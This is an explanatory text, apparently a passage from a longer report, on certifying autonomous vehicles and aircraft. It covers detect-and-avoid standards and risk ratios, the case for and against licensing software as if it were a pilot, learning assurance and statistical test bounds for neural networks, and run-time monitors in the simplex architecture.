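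The single top-level objective in their scheme is to define and fly a path that achieves the purpose of the flight. A *constraint*, such as a minimum altitude, limits that path in advance. A *conflict* is something unplanned that requires a new path or an immediate escape. On a flight from New York to San Francisco, a line of storms is a conflict when the aircraft first detects it. Once the system has planned a way around the storms, they become a constraint on the new path. If the detour makes the original destination or arrival time impossible, the system has to revise the purpose of the flight.

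An autonomous aircraft needs a substitute for the pilot's view. Vajda and Maris propose *digital flight visibility*, the average time or distance ahead at which the aircraft can detect terrain, traffic, weather and obstacles using all its sensors, databases and radio links together. A requirement can then set how far ahead the whole system must detect these things without prescribing a camera or a radar. Even good sensors may fail in conditions where a pilot's eyes would not. For example, a concrete runway and the grass beside it reach the same temperature twice a day, and an infrared camera may then be unable to distinguish them. The warm patch left by an aircraft that waited on the runway can also look like another aircraft to the camera.

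Working from decisions also uncovers duties that a search for the word "pilot" would miss. If a controller tells an electric air taxi to circle for twenty minutes, but it can spare the energy for only fifteen, the system has to work that out and refuse. A pilot would hardly regard this as a separate skill. But the list still depends on what its writers think to include, and Vajda and Maris caution that their examples are not comprehensive. They also assume future flight rules that make aircraft operators fully responsible for keeping clear of other traffic, so some of their functions depend on rules that do not exist yet.

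However engineers compile the list, it must include the useful work the system has to do. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system required only to keep aircraft apart, which it could do perfectly by grounding them all.

### From "see and avoid" to detect-and-avoid

Avoiding other aircraft is the duty that engineers have developed furthest into design requirements. American pilots must see and avoid other traffic and stay "well clear" of it, but the operating rules leave them to judge what counts as well clear. The equivalent function for an unmanned aircraft is *detect-and-avoid*, which software cannot perform until someone defines "well clear" in numbers.

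RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, did so for larger unmanned aircraft in a standard called DO-365. En route, an unmanned aircraft has lost its separation when three things are true together:

- The two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically.
- On their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally.
- They are less than about 35 seconds from their closest approach, or already within 4,000 feet horizontally.

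The time limit makes the protected space larger when aircraft approach each other quickly. When two aircraft meet head-on, it begins about three nautical miles out at a combined speed of 300 knots and about one nautical mile out at 60 knots.

ASTM chose a simpler shape for small drones. In the 2023 edition of its standard, F3442, the well-clear volume was a cylinder around the aircraft, extending 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet above and below. A much smaller cylinder, 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, defined a *near mid-air collision*. Analysts count these near collisions because real ones are too rare to measure. ASTM has since changed the definitions. According to its work item, the *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* will include guidance on new probabilistic versions of both.

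No system will keep every intruder outside the cylinder, so the standard also has to say how often it may fail. It uses a *risk ratio*:

*risk ratio = near collisions with the system ÷ near collisions without it, over the same set of encounters*

Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision if neither aircraft reacts. A risk ratio limit of 0.3 means that no more than 300 near collisions may occur with the system switched on, including any new ones that its own manoeuvres cause. According to ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), the 2023 edition's limits for intruders that do not broadcast their position were 0.3 for near collisions and 0.5 for loss of well clear.

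ASSURE is a university research alliance funded by the FAA, and it wanted to know how these limits compare with human pilots. Its researchers put eye-tracking glasses on pilots at a flight school in Mississippi and arranged for other aircraft to pass below them. The pilots did not know the true purpose of the flight. A safety pilot in the right-hand seat watched a traffic display. These are the results for encounters with crewed aircraft:

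| Encounter | Times the pilot saw the other aircraft | Average distance when seen (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking a small aeroplane | 55 of 60 | 1.35 |
| Overtaking a helicopter | 15 of 33 | 0.77 |
| Helicopter crossing from the left | 8 of 11 | 0.73 |
| Helicopter crossing from the right | 4 of 11 | 1.02 |
| Helicopter head-on | 6 of 24 | 0.45 |

Even a pilot who sees the other aircraft may not avoid it. In their standard simulation, the researchers allowed twelve seconds between a sighting and the turn away. In that time, two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 100 knots, close the gap between them by two-thirds of a nautical mile. Pilots saw the helicopter head-on at a shorter average distance than that, so a typical head-on sighting would have come too late.

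To get from sightings to risk ratios, the researchers used a model in which the chance of spotting an aircraft in any given second is roughly

*β × A ÷ r²*

where *A* is the visible area of the other aircraft, *r* is its distance and *β* stands for the pilot's attentiveness. Haze reduces the chance further. An aircraft at half the distance is four times as likely to catch the pilot's eye. The researchers estimated *β* from the flights and then simulated thousands of encounters between two crewed aircraft. They counted the efforts of both pilots, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft can seldom see a small drone, and the drone has to make up for that.

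At most of the attentiveness levels they tried, the results were in line with ASTM's limits. A small drone that meets the standard should therefore avoid a crewed aircraft about as well as two human pilots avoid each other. This is useful support for the limits but not very strong, because the subjects were students in cruising flight over one flat part of the country, some types of encounter were rare, and the FAA had not finished reviewing the report. ASTM intends to consider this and other research when it next revises the ratios.

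Matching human pilots would also not keep the number of collisions steady as drones add traffic. A risk ratio applies to each encounter, so if drones double the number of encounters, the expected number of near collisions doubles too. ASSURE warns that its simulations may need updating as unmanned traffic grows. A separate question, which has also come up in the law on driverless cars, is whether human performance is the right benchmark at all.

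A manufacturer cannot measure these ratios by flying a drone at other aircraft thousands of times. In a guide updated in January 2026, ASTM recommends using a limited number of flight tests to check models of the sensors and the aircraft, then calculating the ratios in simulation. The result depends on whether the simulated encounters resemble those the drone will meet.

ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) claims that a system which meets it achieves the safety intent of "see and avoid", provided the aviation authority agrees. It goes further than a pilot's eyes can by applying at night and in cloud, but it is much narrower in other respects. It covers only drones no more than 25 feet across and slower than 100 knots, in airspace where they should meet a crewed aircraft no more than once in four days on average. It sets no limits yet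 for encounters between two drones, and it excludes birds, weather, terrain and obstacles. A pilot looking out for other aircraft will also see a crane or a thunderstorm, but a drone needs a separate requirement for each.

### A police officer at a junction

A driver must obey a police officer who is directing traffic. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which many countries have adopted, gives the officer's instructions priority over lights, signs and road markings. It also describes a few gestures, such as an arm raised upright to stop traffic, and this is enough guidance for a human driver.

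An engineer has to break the duty to obey a person directing traffic into steps. The car must detect a person in the road, recognise that this person has authority, read the gesture, work out whether it is meant for this car or the one behind, and follow it even when it contradicts a green light. Authority is probably the hardest to specify, because a road worker with a sign may have it while someone in a police costume does not. On a wet night, the car may detect only a dark shape with a torch, and the officer's gestures may not appear in any convention.

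Each step then needs figures like those for detect-and-avoid, such as the distance and light in which the car must recognise the officer and how often it may fail. To compare the car with people, researchers would have to measure how often drivers misread an officer, as ASSURE measured how often pilots overlook a helicopter. The requirement also has to cover what the car does when the software cannot classify the gesture. Stopping may be the wrong response, because the officer may be waving traffic away from a fire and a stopped car could block the fire engine.

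### Licensing the machine instead

It would be quicker to test the machine as an examiner tests a pilot than to list its duties, because no one would first have to write down everything that competence involves. Mark Roboff, who chaired an industry committee on certifying artificial intelligence, proposed this for neural networks in Aviation Week. The authority would assess whether the training data represent the real world, as the equivalent of ground school. It would also set requirements for the simulators and procedures used to test the system, which would take the place of the flight with an examiner.

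Fisher and colleagues also start from the human licence, but use it as a source of requirements. They ask what the licence tests, what is taken for granted because the candidate is human, which laws apply and when breaking them is justified, and what assumptions about the user are built into the controls. Some tests have to change, such as the written exam. Examiners can learn something about people from it because people cannot memorise everything and must reason about the subject. Software could store every answer and be unable to apply any of them, so Fisher and colleagues would test its knowledge in scenarios where it has to choose the right action. Other tests can be dropped, such as any check on whether the candidate is impulsive or takes criticism badly.

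The behaviour to be assessed can be sorted into three layers. *Reactions* are the quick adjustments that an autopilot makes. *Rules* are explicit requirements, such as the rules of the air. *Principles* cover situations that the rules do not fit, where a pilot would rely on airmanship. For instance, a car may have to cross to the wrong side of the road to pass an obstacle. A failing drone may have to leave its permitted area and come down in an empty field because staying inside it would mean crashing among people. If the software ranks these priorities explicitly, engineers can verify the ranking directly. Otherwise, they have to test the software with scenarios.

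Someone still has to decide the ranking, and the law may not help. Fisher and colleagues report that, when they wrote, German law did not let a driver exceed the speed limit even to save a life. In American aviation, only the pilot in command may depart from the rules in an emergency. Blanks, Cook and colleagues point out in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*, another AC377 paper, that not even the airline has that authority. They suggest that an operator might write emergency actions in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. That would work for foreseen emergencies, but the pilot's authority exists largely to deal with unforeseen ones.

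Blanks and colleagues consider traditional licensing "no longer appropriate" for functions that automation takes over. They ask what an airline pilot's eyesight test would mean for a system that does not use human sight. This question is central to the check-ride argument. Examiners know how human eyesight fails, so reading a chart is a good test of it. An examiner using the same chart would not discover that an infrared camera fails to detect the runway twice a day.

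The FAA has a related warning for designers, pilots and operators: "Automation is a tool, not a person." It advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can give people a wrong idea of what a system can do. The warning does not mention licensing, but a licence for software would invite the same mistake on a larger scale, since it would suggest that a licensed system could do whatever a licensed pilot can.

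An examiner can infer a person's untested abilities from a short test, but new software may have unrelated skills. It might land more smoothly than any pilot and fail completely when rain covers a lens. Developers can also tune a system, deliberately or not, to the kind of test they expect, in which case a pass is weak evidence of its other abilities. Wrongly passing a system would also do more harm than wrongly passing a pilot, because the approval would cover a whole fleet.

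Software is easier to test than a person in some ways, because it does not get tired and engineers can run it through a million simulated landings, change one detail and run them again. Such thorough testing could provide much better evidence than a check ride. But the test designers would have to decide which details to vary and what counts as a pass, and for that they would need the list of duties that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary. They would also have to repeat the relevant tests after each software update, because a change that improves one manoeuvre may make another worse.

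## Assuring a component that was trained, not programmed

A requirement such as "find the runway from three nautical miles away in light rain" is fairly easy to test but almost impossible to program line by line, because nobody can describe how every runway looks in every light. Engineers instead show a neural network thousands of pictures in which people have marked the runway. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings, its *weights*, until its output matches the marks closely enough. If this learned component mistakes a motorway for a runway, a pilot on board may notice. Without a pilot, the developer needs good evidence before the first flight that such mistakes will be rare enough, and the established ways of producing that evidence assume that a person wrote the software.

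### Why the usual software checks fail

Developers who follow DO-178C, aviation's software standard, trace every requirement to lines of code and every line back to a requirement. A line that serves no requirement points to a mistake or a forgotten requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain that training largely removes this link. The code that runs a network is short and ordinary, but the network's behaviour is in its weights, and an engineer cannot trace a requirement such as handling rain to a particular weight.

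Testers also measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that their tests have run. If a program contains code for handling a stuck landing gear, coverage will stay below 100% until a test simulates one. A neural network does much the same arithmetic on every picture, using all its neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while giving almost no information about how the network will handle the next picture.

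Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a trained model is not random, since it responds consistently to similar inputs once its weights are fixed. But its logic comes from correlations in the training data, and some of those may be accidental. If most of the runways in the training pictures had grass beside them, the network may have learned to look partly for grass, and a code review would not reveal this because nobody programmed it.

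### Learning assurance, step by step

The proposed replacement is *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and handles inputs that were not in its training data. Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024 as guidance rather than law, sets out these activities as a long list of numbered objectives.

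Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs back up through tests at each level. Learning assurance adds another V, which makes a *W-shaped process*. In the first V, developers take the component from its requirements through data and training to a verified model on their computers. In the second, they move the model onto the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

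The developer begins by stating what the component must do and in which conditions. The component needs its own operational design domain (ODD), more detailed than that of the surrounding system. For example, a landing system's ODD may limit visibility and time of day, while the component's ODD also covers the brightness and contrast of the camera image and blur from vibration. The component's ODD may be narrower than the system's if the model performs well in only part of it. The requirements must also include a way to detect inputs outside the component's ODD.

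In a trained component, the data take over much of the role that detailed design requirements have in ordinary software. EASA wants developers to record where each item came from, check the labels, and show that the data are complete and representative. Data are *complete* if they cover the whole domain, and *representative* if conditions occur in them about as often as they will in service. One way to check completeness is to divide the domain into boxes, such as "low sun, wet runway, slight blur", and count the examples in each. This works for a few measurable parameters, but EASA concedes that nobody can codify every background that might appear in a picture, and that most assessments of completeness will need a lot of expert judgement.

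Developers then split the data into a *training set* for adjusting the weights, a *validation set* for comparing candidate models, and a *test set* held back for verification. In safety-related uses, the test set may not share any data point with the others. Following that rule literally would not be enough, because two video frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but show practically the same scene. If a model were trained on one and tested on the other, its test score would reflect memorization.

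Before training, the developer documents the network's design, the learning algorithm and the acceptable levels of error. Training depends partly on chance because the weights usually start from random values, so EASA also asks for evidence that it is repeatable and that small changes to the data do not produce a very different model. When developers start from a network that another company has trained, EASA would have them analyse and deactivate the functions they do not need. It is unclear how anyone would do this when every function uses the same weights, although the requirement is sensible for ordinary software.

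Verification covers performance on the test set, small disturbances such as sensor noise, and adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It also includes inputs from outside the domain and *adversarial* inputs, which testers design to make the model fail. EASA suggests that the tests cover every pair of domain parameters. Twenty parameters at five settings each have trillions of full combinations but only 4,750 combinations of two settings, and one test covers many of these at once. However, tests that cover every pair may still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet runway and snow along its edges.

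To run the verified model on the aircraft, engineers freeze its weights, convert it into another format and often store its numbers less precisely to save memory. These steps can change the model's answers, so EASA expects engineers to rerun the test set on the converted model and explain any difference. Existing hardware guidance does not cover the timing behaviour of some of the chips that suit neural networks best, such as graphics processors. Finally, the engineers connect the component to the real sensors and test it against its requirements, then move on to conventional system testing.

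Because these measures may not be enough, a separate part of EASA's framework deals with the risk that remains when developers cannot fully open the "black box". It calls for other protections around the component.

### How much a test set can prove

One of EASA's objectives asks for *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse a model may perform in service than it did in development. A bound based on the training set has to allow for the fact that the algorithm chose this model, out of a vast family of possible ones, because it fitted those data. EASA quotes this example:

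*gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]*

*n* is the number of training examples, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and *d*, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. If *d* is one million, then with ten million examples the bound guarantees only that the error rate in service is within 55 percentage points of the error rate in training. Narrowing the gap to one point would take more than 120 billion examples. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

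The test set offers a better route, because the developer fixed the model before using it. Suppose each test picture scores 1 if the component gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by *ε* or more is at most

*exp(−2nε²)*

where *n* is now the number of test samples. Setting this to 5% gives *n = ln 20 ÷ 2ε²*:

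| Margin between measured and true error rate | Independent samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 15,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million |
| 0.0001 | about 150 million |

If a runway finder fails on 2% of 15,000 independent pictures, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3%. The size of the network makes no difference. But a margin ten times smaller needs a hundred times as many samples. (These figures only guard against a true rate that is too high. Bounding the gap in both directions takes about a fifth more.)

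Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than necessary when errors are very rare. If the component makes no mistakes in about 30,000 independent samples, a more exact calculation puts its true error rate below 0.0001 at the same confidence. That is far fewer than 150 million samples, although a few mistakes would increase the number needed.

Both calculations assume that the samples are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as later flights, that the labels are right, and that nobody used the test set to choose the model. These assumptions are hard to satisfy. A camera that takes 30 frames a second collects 15,000 frames in just over eight minutes, and they might all show one runway on one afternoon. If each landing supplies only one truly independent sample, collecting 150 million samples would take every airline flight in the world for roughly four years. Even a very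 large set of pictures taken at European airports in summer would reveal little about how the model performs in Norway in January.

An error rate per frame is also different from a failure rate per flight hour. At 30 frames a second, an error rate of 0.0001 means about eleven wrong answers an hour. Software can discard an isolated wrong answer by comparing it with the frames around it, but this comparison does not help if glare causes wrong answers for ten seconds in a row. The developer therefore also has to show how errors cluster in time.

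### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification avoids sampling by proving that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Many networks consist of neurons that pass on a positive input (on) and output zero otherwise (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network reduces to a simple linear formula that a computer can check. But a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

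The classic case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early version took its turn advice from a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in about three megabytes. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) used their verifier, Reluplex, to prove for nearly all of these networks that, within set ranges of speed and distance, the network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. They also found an input for which one network violated a property it was supposed to have.

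Those proofs concerned one piece of advice at a time. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran (2022) studied what happens when an aircraft follows the advice, moves, and then receives more. They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flew in a straight line, but still found situations in which the early prototype's advice led to a collision. A correct proof about a component can therefore leave the aircraft unsafe if the proven property omits something important, in this case the combined effect of successive pieces of advice.

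Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, first computes rough limits on each neuron's output and splits the problem into cases only where the limits are too loose. Such tools can handle some image networks with millions of weights. But they usually prove only *local robustness* for these networks, meaning that no sufficiently small change to the pixels of one particular picture will alter the answer, so each picture needs its own proof. ACAS Xu had a few inputs with clear meanings, such as distance and speed, whereas nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a runway. In the Concept Paper, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they appear limited to such local evaluations for now.

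The proofs can also be wrong. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) showed that a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can certify a network that fails on a real computer, which rounds numbers. More recently, researchers built SoundnessBench, a collection of networks with deliberately hidden failures, and used it to find bugs in leading verifiers. An authority that accepts a proof would therefore want evidence about the tool that produced it and about the version of the network that runs on the aircraft.

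### A standard that stops at level C

EASA's objectives are one agency's guidance, and the industry wants a standard that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic accept, as they do DO-178C. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 that is writing this standard under two numbers, ED-324 and ARP6983. It fits between the existing standards for aircraft systems and the ones for software and hardware, all of which stay unchanged. It uses the W-shaped process and gives developers objectives for each stage, with more objectives where a failure would be more serious.

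The committee described a draft to the FAA in August 2025. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic equipment, but only some kinds of learning:

- Training must be *supervised*, which means that the model learns from examples with known answers.
- Training must take place offline, and the model may not go on adapting in service.
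- The component may not need a design assurance level (DAL) above C, the level for failures classed as major.

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, will not be covered until a later issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues report no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

EASA set the same ceiling for aircraft components in 2024, and a lower one, level D, for models that learn from unlabelled data. It also barred designers from using the system's architecture to lower the level of items inside a learned component, a familiar way to avoid the limit. For air traffic software, the draft standard goes one level higher than EASA has said it will initially accept.

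In an aircraft without a pilot, a failure that would otherwise be major can become hazardous or catastrophic because there is no crew to contain it. The component then needs level B or A, which is above the ceiling. A runway finder that qualifies under the new standard as a pilot's aid could therefore fall outside it in an aircraft that lands itself, even with identical weights. This makes learning assurance in its present form available mainly where a human backstop or some other protection already limits the harm.

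The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's annual report, released that month, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and it appears to be unpublished. The exact day probably means little, because the page also gives 31 December for two finished reports that the committee dates differently. Supporting material, including worked examples, is due in mid-2027.

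### Europe's rules in preparation

When companies proposed to put neural networks in small aeroplanes, EASA issued a *special condition*, an extra requirement for features that the normal rules do not cover, without waiting for a standard. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (EASA, 2022) requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper. Guidance can therefore bind a particular project before it becomes a general rule.

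On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, and covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Unmanned Airspace reported at the time that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

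On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described that second proposal as still to come. Comments on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, does not mention a second proposal among the agency's recent work. It lists a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, from June. That issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations without a human present.

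Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA's main worry about ED-324 is whether it will be ready in time to support these rules. Without it, applicants would have legal requirements but no agreed industry method for meeting them.

### Judging the process or the model

The FAA has a more basic objection. As Bezzecchi and colleagues report it, the agency thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that they deploy. In meetings with industry, it described six characteristics for which developers should set requirements and then supply evidence. The last column gives examples for a runway finder:

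| Characteristic | What the developer assesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the expected output in the data | Distance between the predicted and marked runway edges |
| Behaviour | Output inside the ODD, and output when the input lies outside it | What it reports over open sea |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model makes predictions | Share of runways it misses |
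| Level of confidence | How good the output is, in statistical terms | Range within which that share probably lies |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes after a small change in the input | Shift in the predicted runway when the picture gets slightly darker |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Examples at every permitted sun angle |

Reviewers also judge conventional software by its development process, and the FAA has accepted this approach for decades. It works because they can inspect each step from requirement to design to code. Training produces millions of numbers that nobody can review, so a careful process is weaker evidence of a good result. A team could follow every rule and still produce a network that responds to grass instead of the object it was meant to detect.

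However, the FAA's measurements depend on the data behind them. An expected error of 1% means little if the test pictures are unrepresentative or came from the same flights as the training pictures, and only evidence about the process can rule that out. The committee calls its own draft performance-based. The two sides seem to agree that developers need both kinds of evidence, but disagree about which should matter more. This disagreement is expensive for developers, who may need two sets of evidence for one component.

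EASA and the FAA disagree because EASA writes general guidance first, whereas the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence, the FAA distinguishes "learned" models, whose weights stay fixed, from "learning" ones, which keep changing in service. It plans to start with fixed models in low-criticality functions. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights could provide early experience.

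Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, served as a test case. A compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. The function has DAL D, the lowest level that requires any assurance, because it only gives advice and the pilot is always in the loop. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the data and training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements, and recorded the agreement in an *issue paper*, the FAA's usual tool for settling novel questions in a single project. The network had to meet the normal standard of rigour even though it was a small part of a larger system.

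Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the applicant's own account. The case does show that an authority can accept a neural network without new legislation, but the task was easier to assure than a runway finder's. Collins already had an algorithm that computed good answers, which presumably let its engineers generate and check as many examples as they liked. A poor recommendation might waste some fuel, and the pilot can ignore it. The FAA and Collins chose the function for its low criticality, so that they could study the new kinds of evidence without much risk.

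### The same problem on the road

Car makers faced this problem earlier, because their cameras already relied on neural networks to find pedestrians and lane markings. ISO 26262, the standard behind the controllability ratings, covers malfunctions. A network that misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense, and neither had Uber's software in the Tempe crash.

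ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this gap under the name *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, such as a low sun or a person pushing a bicycle, that expose a weakness in a system even when all its parts work. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the design or narrow the conditions in which the system may operate. The manufacturer must search for unknown hazardous scenarios through simulation and road testing until it can argue that few enough remain. The standard leaves the manufacturer to set and justify the acceptable level of risk.

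ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is more specific about artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. It builds on the other two by tracing unsafe behaviour to its causes in the data, the model or the training. It shares much with learning assurance, including safety requirements for the learned component, management of data sets, verification, and monitoring after release.

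Researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 called AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*), which was also consulted in the drafting of ED-324. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage developers write an explicit argument that their evidence is good enough. One example in the guidance turns the need to see pedestrians into a rule that the component may not miss a person in more than one video frame out of five. Writing the argument down exposes assumptions, such as that missing one frame in five is safe at the car's speed. Markus Borg and colleagues later applied the whole method to an emergency braking system and published the result, although they tested the system only in a simulator and within a very restricted domain.

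Unlike the aviation draft, none of these documents excludes the most dangerous functions, so a car maker may use them for a network that decides whether the road ahead is clear. This difference reflects regulation more than knowledge, because the road documents are voluntary and do not solve the problems of completeness and rare errors that limit the first issue of the aviation document to level C.

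### Retraining an approved model

Developers will want to change their models after approval. Because EASA does not accept models that learn in service, each change produces a new, fixed version. The Concept Paper sorts changes to previously approved models by what is different:

| Change | Example | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model works | A function approved for one airport moves to another | New domain limits, with new data to match |
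| What the model does | A detector of aircraft must now detect drones | Almost everything from the requirements onwards |
| Development tools | A newer version of the training software | No new data, but renewed checks on the data sets and the component |
| Hardware on board | A new processor | No new data, but a revised architecture and renewed checks on the component |

A common reason for retraining does not fit neatly into any row. Suppose airlines report that an approved runway finder sometimes mistakes a motorway near one airport for a runway. The developer wants to add pictures of the motorway and retrain the model, keeping the same location, task, tools and hardware.

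A correction to ordinary software may change ten lines. Engineers can trace those lines to the requirements they serve and concentrate their tests there. Retraining a neural network can change every weight. A network that has learned to stop mistaking a motorway for a runway may also have become worse at finding short runways in the rain, and the developer cannot tell without testing for it. Retraining only the last layers changes fewer weights, but it can still affect every output because all outputs pass through those layers.

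Much of the earlier work remains useful, including the requirements, the labelled data and the test procedures. The old test results do not carry over to a changed model, because a statistical bound applies to one fixed model. EASA warns that correcting a model can also invalidate the test set and make a new one necessary, since engineers who have studied the model's failures on that set are no longer testing on unseen data. For a margin of 0.01, correcting a fault at one airport could require another 15,000 independent pictures.

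Until the authority accepts the new version, the old one stays in service with a known fault. An airline can warn its pilots about the motorway, but the operator of a pilotless aircraft would probably have to remove that airport from the approved domain and stop flying there.

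## Monitors and fallback manoeuvres in place of a human takeover

Repeating a runway finder's tests after every retraining would matter less if a simpler system on the aircraft could catch dangerous outputs from any version of the network. Today a pilot catches them. Engineers can replace the pilot in this role with *run-time assurance*, an architecture in which a simpler, verified monitor checks a complex function during operation and can take control away from it.

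The US Air Force already flies with such a system, with a human pilot in the role of the complex function. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

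### How the simplex architecture works

Engineers call the basic design the *simplex architecture*. It has a complex function, a monitor, a switch and a backup controller, and it repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The complex function proposes a command, such as a steering angle.
2. The monitor predicts where the vehicle would be a moment later if it followed the command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
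4. If it could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise the switch gives control to the backup.

Suppose the vehicle starts in a state from which the backup can recover. Every command that passes the check leads to another such state. When a command fails the check, the vehicle has not yet carried it out, so the backup can still recover. This holds no matter how the complex function works or how badly it behaves. Engineers therefore have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat this verification when they change the complex function.

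The argument depends on correct sensor data, an accurate model of how the vehicle moves, and a check that finishes in time. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the complex function itself.

### Placing the boundary

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. The smaller *safe set* contains the states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking one. In their example, a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it can't avoid the wall. A monitor has to keep the vehicle in the safe set, because by the time the car reaches the edge of the constraint set, the backup can no longer prevent a crash.

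For a car that can only brake, the safe set is easy to calculate. With speed *v*, greatest deceleration *a* and distance *d* to the wall, the car can stop in time if

*v² ≤ 2ad*

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 56 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to braking before the car is 56 metres from the wall, because the computer takes time to react and the brakes take time to engage. If the delay is half a second, the car covers another 15 metres, so the boundary has to be at least 71 metres from the wall. On a wet road the car may brake at only 4 m/s², and if it switched at 71 metres it would hit the wall at about 76 km/h. The designer must either assume the worst grip the car will meet or find a reliable way to measure grip.

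*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin. Engineers take the region from which the backup can recover and shrink it by the furthest the vehicle's state could move in one time step. The backup takes over as soon as the vehicle leaves the smaller region.

A monitor with too wide a safety margin makes the vehicle useless, since a car that brakes for every obstacle 200 metres away cannot drive through a town. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers of Auto GCAS decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

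Aircraft and cars have many more variables than distance and speed. Engineers can map the safe set in advance, but this may be intractable for complex vehicles, and the mapped set may be much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre on board before accepting each command. The simulation has to end in a state that stays safe, which may be standing still for a car or flying in a circle for an aeroplane. Its predictions get less accurate the further ahead it runs.

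Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can even replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. But safe switching is still limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

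### ASTM's standard for aircraft

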